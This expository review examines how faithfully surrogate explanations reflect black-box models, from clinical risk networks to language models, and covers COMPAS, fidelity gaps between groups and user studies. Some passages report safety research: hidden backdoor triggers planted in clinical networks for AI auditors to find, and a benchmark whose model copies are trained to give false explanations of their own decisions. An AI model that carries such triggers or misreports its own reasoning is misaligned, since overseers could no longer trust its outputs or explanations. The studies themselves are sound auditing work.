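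Even faithfulness correlation could not detect an explanation that had all its effects at half their true size, because halving every attribution leaves a correlation unchanged. LIME's curves in this study did have the wrong scale, so this kind of error is realistic. Selbæk and Hammer also caution that they computed some of the scores from the same curves they had damaged. Damaging the attributions before smoothing them into curves might produce a different ranking.

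Another way to test a score is to give it an explanation known to be perfect. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, did this with decision trees trained on artificial images of shapes. Even the best of four fidelity scores was 30% away from the value a perfect explanation should get. However, the researchers had to define the perfect explanation themselves, which they did by counting each pixel on the tree's path to its answer and weighting it by how well it separated the training images. Other weightings are defensible, so part of the 30% may reflect their choice of weighting.

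*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different criteria for faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. Deliberately damaging explanations helps resolve such disagreements because the correct ranking is known in advance. This can show which criterion is wrong about that kind of damage, although a different criterion might fail on another kind.

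### Subtle and unplanned flaws

An explainer or score that fails one of these tests has a real defect, because the researchers know the right answer. Passing is weaker evidence. The stroke audit used large flaws, such as subtracting 1 from the log-odds, which cuts a patient's odds of dying by 63%. The prompt also listed the three kinds of problem, so the audit does not show what Astra would find without being told what to look for. Since the trial's data are public, Astra may also have encountered some of the results before, which could have helped it propose relationships.

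Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted a wider range of flaws in small networks trained to apply four written rules for deciding which radiotherapy requests a physicist should review. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 had to find the flaws by reading the networks' weights, without running any code. It identified all 15 flaws that disabled a whole rule or shifted a threshold. Three other networks had a hidden trigger, an error confined mainly to tumour target volumes between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, and Claude found only one of these.

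Claude was also poor at recognising healthy networks. Of five without a planted flaw, it cleared two normally and a third only after the researchers forced a tentative answer. It raised a false alarm on the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. In an earlier trial, it found the planted flaw in four networks but missed an accidental flaw, which made them wrongly let through about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Claude would have had a perfect score if the test had counted only planted flaws. Nusrat and Nusrat caught the accidental flaw by comparing the networks' decisions with the written rules. A hospital cannot make that comparison when it has no complete set of rules for who will die.

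Planted flaws can also differ from what the researchers intended. One trigger network almost always failed when the jawbone lay outside the target volume and hardly ever failed when part of it lay inside, although the training labels made no such distinction. In a simulation, Liu and Yang lowered the recorded risk of older women farmers by 3.0 in log-odds, but the network trained on those records lowered it by only 1.6. Researchers who plant a flaw through the training data therefore have to measure what the model learned before they grade any answers. With that done, Astra found the farmers' subgroup in all six runs in which it could run code, so its success does not depend on flaws being added after training.

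A hospital could run such a test on its own network, since planting a flaw takes only a few lines of code to alter the network's output. It would learn the most by starting with a large flaw and shrinking it until the auditor or the surrogate no longer reveals it, which would give an estimate of the smallest error of that kind it could expect to catch. None of these studies did this systematically, but Astra missed one reversal in the stroke models, where the effect averaged 0.29 before Liu and Yang reversed it. This suggests that the smallest detectable flaw may not be much smaller than the ones they planted.

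## Evidence from language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. It has far more weights than the hospital's network, and the company that owns it often keeps them secret. No small tree or additive model could imitate it on open-ended text, so researchers use other stand-ins. Some study a different language model whose weights are public. Others replace part of the model with a more readable copy. Either way, they have to show that the stand-in agrees with the original, and how well it agrees depends on whether they compare only the outputs or also the computation that produced them.

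### Open models in place of closed ones

Users of a closed model see only its text and, at best, the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested whether an open model can show what drives a closed model's answers. They compared eleven models: four open models from the Llama family, four from the Qwen family, and three closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite).

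Their main test used the 3,270 validation questions of BoolQ, a larger collection of yes-or-no questions that each come with a passage to read. They turned each answer into a single number, the log-odds:

$$\ell = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation (r²) between two models' log-odds over all the questions. To find out which sentences drove an answer, the researchers used a leave-one-out method. They deleted one sentence from the prompt, asked again and recorded the change:

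$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{full prompt}) - \ell(\text{prompt without the sentence})$$

If the log-odds of "yes" are 2.0 with a sentence and 0.5 without it, the sentence contributed 1.5. Attribution fidelity is the r² between the changes in two models' log-odds when the same sentences are deleted, here over 27,516 deletions. Both measures work on closed models if the company reveals token probabilities. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their token probabilities are not available.

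| BoolQ questions included | Median r², answers | Median r², attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| True answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| True answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| True answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The first row suggests that models often give the same answer for different reasons. Measurement noise does not explain the 0.451, since repeating the measurements gave an r² of at least 0.913. But most of the difference between the two columns disappears once we separate the questions by their true answer.

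For example, suppose two models each have average log-odds of +2 when the true answer is yes and −2 when it is no, plus independent random variation with variance 1. Among questions with the same true answer, the models' log-odds are uncorrelated. Over all the questions, the shared difference between yes and no adds 4 to both the covariance and each variance, so the correlation is 4/5 and r² is 0.64. The models appear to agree closely only because both usually get the answer right. This effect does not inflate agreement between attributions, because the subtraction removes each question's starting level.

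The last two rows reverse the order, but they should be read with caution because keeping only questions that both models answer correctly narrows the range of their log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation. Chlenski and colleagues present this comparison only as a diagnostic. It is safer to conclude that the 0.718 overstates how closely the models agree on individual questions. Agreement on attributions is moderate for whole sentences but falls to 0.168 when the researchers delete single words.

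The study also examined the internal workings of the open models. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. When averaged, these weights were very similar across models (median r² of 0.904), yet one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Deleting a sentence changes the answer only if it moves the model's internal state towards "yes" or "no". The distance a deletion moved the state was similar across models (0.843), but the direction was much less so (0.201), and most movements barely affected the choice between yes and no.

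Part of the mismatch arises because attention weights are never negative, whereas a sentence can push the answer either way. When the researchers ignored direction and considered only sentences from the passage, the distance one model's state moved explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another's attributions. Internal measurements from one model can therefore apply to another, but similar attention is poor evidence that they do.

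An open model can still be a useful guide to a closed one on some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify which sentence in a passage mattered most to GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. Guessing would have been right 29% of the time, but matching words reached 63%, so a language model was not needed for much of Qwen's success. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which it was a good guide.

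Researchers can inspect Qwen's 14 billion weights and run experiments on them, but the weights are not readable, and researchers still have to explain what they find. Qwen was also not trained to imitate GPT-4o. Researchers can therefore study it in place of a closed model, but it is not an interpretable surrogate for one.

### Replacement models

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a more readable copy of the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has millions of features, but only about one or two hundred are active for any token. One feature becomes active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Training penalises both errors in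 reproducing the MLPs' outputs and the use of many features at once, so the transcoder, like any surrogate, balances accuracy against simplicity.

Swapping the copy in for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is only partly readable because the attention parts are unchanged. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives about 50% as the match rate on the Pile, a large text collection. But the 50% is not the match rate for ordinary text, because Anthropic's researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excluded tokens the original got wrong, as well as easy tokens, on which the two models would probably agree more often.

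More recent match rates are much higher, but they come from easier or narrower tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match rate for a model with 0.6 billion weights, on prompts from its own tasks. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports disagreement on 9.2% to 13.6% of tokens, depending on how many features may be active. Its adapters have much less to imitate because they copy only what further training changed in a model.

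Ameisen and colleagues do not rely on the plain replacement model to explain a particular answer. They build a local version for one prompt, keeping the original's attention patterns fixed and adding back whatever the copy got wrong at each layer. In symbols, they use

$$f = g + (f - g)$$

where g is the copy's output and f − g its error. The local version matches the original exactly on that prompt, but any copy would, however bad, once someone had added back its errors. The match is therefore no evidence of fidelity. What matters is how much of the answer depends on the corrections, which appear in the resulting diagram as "error nodes" with no readable meaning.

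On one example prompt, researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output through features back to the words of the prompt. With a simpler design that used a separate transcoder for each layer, they could trace 37%. On a disguised request for password-stealing software, almost everything at the disguised words was error, so they could not trace why the model refused.

They also altered some of the internal values in both the original and the local version and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences then grew from layer to layer. So although the local version matched the original on the unaltered prompt, it did not fully match it after a change.

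### Putting a reconstruction back into the model

A sparse autoencoder takes the activation at a single point in a language model (a long list of numbers), re-expresses it as a few active features, and approximately rebuilds the original list from them. Researchers can then replace the original activation with the rebuilt one, let the model finish its calculation, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token.

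They usually measure prediction by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) call the increase in cross-entropy the splice cost. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) converts the increase into a share of the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{rebuilt}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

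Here CE is cross-entropy, and the "zero" run replaces the whole activation with zeros. A score of 1 means the rebuilt activation gives the same cross-entropy as the original, and 0 means it does no better than zeros. The formula has the same form as retained discrimination, with zeros instead of guessing as the baseline.

The lower baseline is a choice, however. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the activation with its average instead of zeros. Suppose the cross-entropy is 3.0 with the original activation, 3.3 with the rebuilt one, 6.0 with the average and 9.0 with zeros. The same autoencoder recovers 95% of the loss if the baseline is zeros but 90% if it is the average.

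The original model is the upper baseline for both autoencoders and replacement models, because their purpose is to explain that model. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, an explanation taken from a replacement model is first an explanation of the replacement, and it holds for the original only if the two match. A stronger language model would be irrelevant as a baseline, just as a stronger classifier is irrelevant to how well a surrogate copies the hospital's network.

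Loss recovered measures accuracy, like the AUC gap, because it compares predictions with the real text. Two measures of fidelity are how often two models predict the same token and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one model's predicted probabilities are from the other's. An autoencoder could change many individual predictions without changing cross-entropy, if the predictions that improved offset those that got worse.

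Reconstruction quality alone can be misleading. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations. But almost all of that variance lay along one direction, which was easy to copy. The autoencoders missed 33% of the variance in the other directions, but this lowered the overall score by only about 0.04 percentage points because those directions held about 1/890 of the total. When they handled the dominant direction separately, the damage from putting the rebuilt activations back into the model fell by up to 44% across the models they tested.

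A stronger baseline can also change the ranking of methods. Ameisen and colleagues switched off the model's weakly active neurons and found that transcoders clearly outperformed the neurons that remained. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) got the same result until they passed the remaining neurons' output through an additional trained linear step. The neurons then reproduced the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

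Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. The comparison slightly favours the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct. Transcoders were better at isolating narrow concepts. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the feature chosen for a phrase contained that phrase 75.6% of the time for transcoders and almost never for neurons.

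*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, replaces the list of features with ordinary prose. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The rebuilt activations explained 60% to 80% of the variance. The descriptions can still contain false details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty, so they can mislead a reader who takes every sentence literally.

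### Readable features against plain probes

If an autoencoder's features correspond to real concepts, they should help people detect those concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this with probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a language model's activations. They collected 113 data sets that each sort examples into two classes, such as headlines that had or had not appeared on a front page. Most of their results come from the model Gemma-2-9B.

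The readable probes used the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average values differed most between the two labels. The plain probes used the raw activations, with methods such as logistic regression and boosted trees. The researchers scored both by ROC-AUC against the true labels. The baseline is therefore the best classifier that someone could fit without the autoencoder, rather than the language model itself, so the test resembles comparing a surrogate with a native model.

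In one study, a hypothetical practitioner tries several methods, picks the one with the best ROC-AUC on validation data and then uses it on new data. Adding readable probes to the options slightly lowered the average ROC-AUC on the test data. The practitioner would have picked a readable probe for 14 of the 113 data sets. Readable probes also brought no average benefit when training data were scarce, one label was rare or some labels were wrong.

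They often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. A feature for the phrase "living room" had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French translations of them.

An earlier Anthropic report had found a slight advantage for feature-based probes on one data set. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how the choice of baseline could produce such a result:

| What the readable probe could use | What the plain probes could use | Readable probe wins |
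|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Each feature's highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either | Last token or a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

Readable features looked much better when only they could draw on the whole prompt, but more than half of that apparent success disappeared once the plain probes could too. The percentages probably come from small counts, since they fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 data sets.

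Readable features did reveal problems in the data. One probe for telling AI-written text from human text relied on a punctuation feature, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They later found that they could have learned this from a plain probe by checking which tokens it responded to most strongly. The readable probe still has the advantage of splitting a prediction into several named parts, and tools for labelling those parts already exist.

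The test seems fairly sound. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that a version of it was the most reliable of the benchmarks examined, although it struggled to distinguish similar autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might improve probes only slightly. Their results count against using current autoencoders to build better classifiers, but they do not show that the features are wrong.

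### What tools add to asking questions

A tool that looks inside a model may seem successful even when ordinary questions would have revealed just as much. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test whether such tools reveal more than questions do. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten inputs. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the inputs. Some copies were also trained to explain their decisions truthfully, some were trained to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain them.

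An AI agent saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and wrote a rule. A second AI model then applied that rule to 90 other cases. The rule is in effect a small surrogate, and its score is the percentage of cases where it matched the copy's decision. The tests used only cases where the copy followed its hidden tree, so the score measures both fidelity to the copy and accuracy against that tree.

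| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

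The only tools that reliably helped were gradients, which measure how strongly small changes to each input would affect the decision, and relevance patching, which refines the same idea. When the copies' explanations of themselves were truthful, asking for those explanations worked best.

Circuit tracing's 73.3% was better than guessing, which would be right about half the time, but no better than the score of an agent that saw only the ten decisions. Even the gradient methods have a smaller lead over a stronger baseline, a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions. It scored 78.5% on the copies with false explanations, almost as much as relevance patching. The program had an unfair advantage, though, because it was written with the knowledge that the hidden rule was a tree. The script that beat the language model in the stroke-model audit had a similar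 advantage.

The agents may also have used some tools poorly, so Zhong and colleagues tested the tools' signals directly by using them to pick out the inputs that belonged to the hidden rule. The gradient methods had a ROC-AUC above 0.79, while the autoencoder signals were at about 0.50, or chance. The autoencoders came from an existing collection and had not been retrained on the 720 copies, so they may have lacked features for the newly learned rules.

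Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave for an earlier study. Agents that could read prose descriptions of the model's activations identified the cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents with the baseline tools, and they could succeed without seeing the training data behind it.

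## Whether a faithful copy is an explanation

A fidelity score measures how often the hospital's surrogate and its network give the same answers. Doctors who ask for an explanation usually want to know why the network gives those answers, and researchers disagree about whether doctors can learn this from a surrogate.

### Fidelity as a minimum requirement

If an account of the network predicts "low risk" for a patient the network classifies as high-risk, the account is wrong about that patient. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies this idea. A fully faithful and complete explanation would make it possible to predict what a model does on new inputs, so the benchmark measures how much an explanation improves such predictions.

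This requirement is hard to reject, but a surrogate can meet much of it without explaining anything. *ALMANACS* points out that if a model usually answers correctly, an "explanation" can help predict its answers even when the method that produced it has no information about the model's workings. The same is true of the hospital's surrogate. Two models that are each right for 90% of patients, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree on

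$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

or 82% of patients, although neither imitates the other. A fidelity of 82% would therefore be no evidence that the surrogate had captured anything particular to the network. Interpolating between familiar cases can also produce good predictions, which is why *ALMANACS* tests explanations on inputs that differ from the explained ones.

High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that the copy is accurate, as Eshbaugh's insurance example showed, or that people can read it, as the 128-term surrogates in the stroke audit showed.

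### Rudin's argument from imperfect copies

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong." If a readable surrogate matched the network perfectly, a hospital could use it instead of the network. If the match is imperfect, the surrogate misdescribes the network for some patients (10% of them if the two agree on 90%). Rudin concludes that doctors who can't tell whether a given explanation is correct can't trust the surrogate or the network it describes.

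That conclusion is too strong for a hospital that runs its own black-box model. Unlike a defendant with a secret risk score, the hospital can run both the model and its surrogate on every patient, see where they disagree, and withhold the surrogate's explanation in those cases.

Comparing a surrogate's answers with the black box's cannot show whether the two models reached them in the same way. Rudin considers this the more important problem, because a surrogate may match a black box almost perfectly while using completely different inputs. The objection also weakens the first half of her argument, which treats a copy with perfect fidelity as the same thing as the original, since two models can give identical answers and still calculate them differently.

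### COMPAS and race

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret risk score used by US courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a regression to the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression gave race a large weight after allowing for age, sex and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin regards the regression as a surrogate that imitated the scores without showing how COMPAS produced them. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can use race to predict a score that depends only on age and criminal history.

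Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal record and no other risk factors. These scores fell by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that, whereas the company's documentation implies that they lie on a straight line.

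A regression that assumes a straight line for age can wrongly attribute the effect of this bend to race. If one group is half 20-year-olds and half 60-year-olds, and another is all 40-year-olds, both have an average age of 40. On the estimated curve, the scores are −1.30 at age 20, −2.24 at 40 and −2.80 at 60, so the mixed-age group averages −2.05 and the other group −2.24. The regression would attribute the difference of 0.19 to group membership, although the scores depend on age alone. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger than white defendants, so a wrong age curve could have distorted ProPublica's estimate too.

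Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve and predicted the rest of the score with and without race. Adding race lowered the typical error from 0.572 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 for boosted trees. They concluded that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS depends on race at most weakly.

A small reduction in error is compatible with a noticeable difference between groups, however. Suppose that race divides the defendants into two equal groups and is unrelated to the other inputs. The linear model's improvement then implies an average difference between the groups of

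$$2\sqrt{0.572^2 - 0.562^2} \approx 0.21$$

For a young defendant, that is equivalent to being almost four years younger. The difference could come from parts of the COMPAS questionnaire that Rudin and colleagues did not have, including all the questions on work, education and drug use. They acknowledge that only the score's designers can check their reconstruction.

One reply to Rudin is that ProPublica mixed up two questions in its regression: whether the COMPAS formula uses race, and whether Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants of the same age and record. A surrogate with the right age curve could answer the second question, which is about the formula's results, without showing how the formula works. The second question may also matter more to a defendant. Rudin's proposal allows for such models, since she would call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead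 of explanations.

The example is also less favorable to surrogates than most cases would be, because ProPublica could not change a defendant's answers and see how the score moved, as the hospital can with its network. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) considers ProPublica's findings unconfirmed but still objects to secret scores, partly because the inputs are hard to check. That is a serious problem for a form with 137 entries. If clerks make mistakes in 1% of entries, about three in four forms contain at least one mistake.

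Other critics accept that surrogates are flawed but doubt that readable models can always replace black boxes. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that many real problems do not fit readable models. *Stop comparing spells* describes a hypothetical readable model that catches 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one that catches 85%, and asks whether a hospital should refuse the opaque one on principle. It answers that such gaps often exist because people have put too little work into the readable model.

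*No silver bullet* argues that even readable models need explaining. A short tree might first test whether a patient is over 70 and then whether her breathing is fast. If fast breathing leads to "high risk" in both age groups, then age makes no difference for a patient who is breathing fast, but a doctor who reads only her path through the tree would think it does.

### Matching answers and matching reasons

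Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it). They show that using fidelity to measure faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption fails because different calculations can give the same answers, so high fidelity cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Low fidelity can still show that an explanation is unfaithful, because a surrogate and a network that give different answers cannot be doing the same calculation.

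Jacovi and Goldberg also apply their standard to Rudin's alternative, treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Some researchers, for example, considered attention weights a built-in explanation of language models, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the models' reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg would rather have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and kinds of input, than require perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. The hospital might report that its surrogate follows the network closely for patients under 65 but poorly for older patients with heart disease. This would partly answer Rudin's worry about the unreliable 10%, because doctors would know which patients to expect it in. Jacovi and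 Goldberg leave it to others to develop the measure.

One measure compares the inputs that the two models rely on. DFKI, a German AI research centre, calls it "internal fidelity" in its online catalogue of metrics. For each patient, the hospital would compute SHAP values for the network and the surrogate and count how many of the top five inputs they share. It could also compare the smallest changes to a patient's record that would reverse each model's prediction.

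Suppose the hospital records each patient's breathing rate on arrival and again ten minutes later, and the two readings are nearly always the same. The network uses the first reading and the surrogate uses the second. The two models agree almost perfectly on real patients. But if the SHAP calculation varies one reading while holding the other fixed, it will attribute the network's output to the first reading and the surrogate's to the second, so comparing the attributions will reveal the mismatch.

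The usual way of estimating SHAP values from queries uses only a model's outputs, including those for invented patients, so the internal fidelity test does not examine the inner workings of either model, despite its name. Two models that gave the same output for every possible input would have the same SHAP values, however differently they worked. Internal fidelity is therefore best understood as a fidelity test on a wider range of cases. It is still worth running because it can reveal differences that ordinary fidelity scores miss. Similarly, language models in an earlier comparison agreed more closely on their answers than on which sentences drove them.

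### Idealisations and approximations

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, yet it helps explain why a sealed can may burst in a fire. The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that surrogates can likewise give people a real understanding of a black box even though they misrepresent it. Andrés Páez had argued in 2019 that explainable AI should aim for understanding and relax the demand that explanations be strictly true, since nobody can meet it for many machine learning models.

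Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter, also writing in 2019, were more sceptical. They accepted that simplified models help trained people predict what a system will do and where it might fail. But they compared such a model to a do-it-yourself kit from which an expert can build explanations, and doubted that handing over the kit explains a decision well. A patient who asks why the hospital sent her home usually wants to know how her case differed from that of someone it admitted.

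The comparison with physics supports surrogates only up to a point. Physicists know what the ideal gas law leaves out and when the omission matters, such as at very high pressure. An additive surrogate leaves out interactions between inputs. That may not matter to a doctor who asks whether the network's predictions generally rise with age, but it matters a lot when a patient's prediction depends on a particular combination of age and blood pressure. The doctor can't tell from a fidelity of 0.9 which situation she is in. The case for calling a surrogate an idealisation is therefore much stronger when its makers report where it fails.

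### Averages that hide groups

A surrogate can have high average fidelity (the share of its answers that match the black box's) and still describe the black box poorly for some groups of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on four data sets. The table shows how many percentage points fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average when the black box was a neural network.

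| Prediction (groups compared) | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (men and women) | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam (five racial groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care (men and women) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending (two racial groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps on the bar exam data are large, but chance probably inflates them. The test set had about 2,000 students, some of the five groups may have been small, and the measure is always taken from the worst group.

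On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. The worse-served group was below the average by a third of that gap, so the better-served group must have made up about a third of the records. Women make up about a third of this data set, so LIME must have described the network less well for men. Balagopalan and colleagues report average fidelity above 85% throughout. If that refers to the same measure, fidelity was about 79% for men and at least 99% for women. LIME may have done better for women because the network rarely predicted a high income for them, which would make those predictions easy to copy.

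The size of a fidelity gap between groups also depends on how fidelity is measured. When a decision tree copied a logistic regression on the intensive care data, the share of the tree's decisions that matched the regression's differed by 1.2 points between men and women. The tree's ROC-AUC, with the regression's decisions as the labels, differed by 8.1 points.

Making explanations shorter can also widen the gaps. SHAP explanations that used every input had no gap, but gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of inputs. Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME got wrong reduced the gaps on three of the four data sets but didn't always remove them.

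In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) traced some of the gaps to the data and the black box. In simulations, LIME's gaps grew when the training data lacked part of one group's range, when inputs affected the outcome differently in the two groups, and when the black box lacked an important input. The effects were larger for neural networks than for linear models. Fitting surrogates better may therefore not be enough to close the gaps. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) adds that explanations can be more complex for one group than for another, and so harder to follow.

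A surrogate can have equal fidelity for every group and still mislead the hospital about whether its network treats groups differently. Suppose the network flags 30% of men and 20% of women as high-risk, while the surrogate flags 26% and 24%. The surrogate could agree with the network on 96% of patients in each group, yet shrink the difference between the groups from 10 percentage points to 2. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate misstates the difference between two groups by exactly the difference between its average errors for them, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Here that is −4 − 4 = −8 points. An auditor should therefore report these signed errors for each group as well as the share of matching answers.

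### Predicting what a model will do

Experiments with people can show whether explanations are useful, but three well-known studies provide only indirect evidence about fidelity because none compared surrogates that differed only in fidelity.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. Trained undergraduates gave 2,166 responses about two neural networks, one that classified movie reviews and one that predicted incomes. In one test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs for new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated their predictions. In the other, they predicted the model's output for an altered version of a case, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was wrong on half the cases, so students could not do well just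 by guessing the true answer.

The table shows the change in the students' accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. LIME and Anchor are local surrogates. Anchor gives a simple rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction.

| Explanation | Movie reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
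| Most similar known case | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Small changes that reverse the answer | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the income data clearly helped. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, showing students a similar case improved their predictions of answers to altered inputs by 9.5 points. These are two significant results out of 20 comparisons, and chance would produce about one. The margins of error are also wide enough that the study could have missed useful improvements.

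A local surrogate can leave out words that affect a network's output. In one case, the network classified the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Changing three words, including "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", changed the classification to negative. LIME had given each of these words a weight below 0.04 and attributed nearly all of the positive score to a constant of 0.91. A student who relied on LIME's weights would have expected the classification to stay the same.

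The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. The combined explanation was among the best rated, although it did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

The Pando benchmark of 2026 came closer to testing faithfulness itself, using AI agents instead of people. Truthful explanations helped the agents predict a model, but false ones did not. People might use such explanations less well.

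### Correcting a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, so no surrogate could have given them a more faithful account of it. Others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight, but both versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment.

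In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a two-input model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw an eight-input model with all its weights were the worst, and did worse even than people who saw no weights. A perfectly faithful explanation therefore helped people predict the model only when the model had few inputs.

Seeing the short model's weights did not make people follow its predictions more closely, although on average they would have done better to copy its estimates than to adjust them. The model greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. A second experiment, with lower prices and 750 new participants, gave the same result.

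Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out unusual apartments, and for these participants, seeing the weights was almost no disadvantage. For the hospital, a warning that a patient is unlike those in the training data might therefore prevent more mistakes than a more faithful surrogate. But the participants were members of the public estimating prices online, and doctors who know their patients might notice more.

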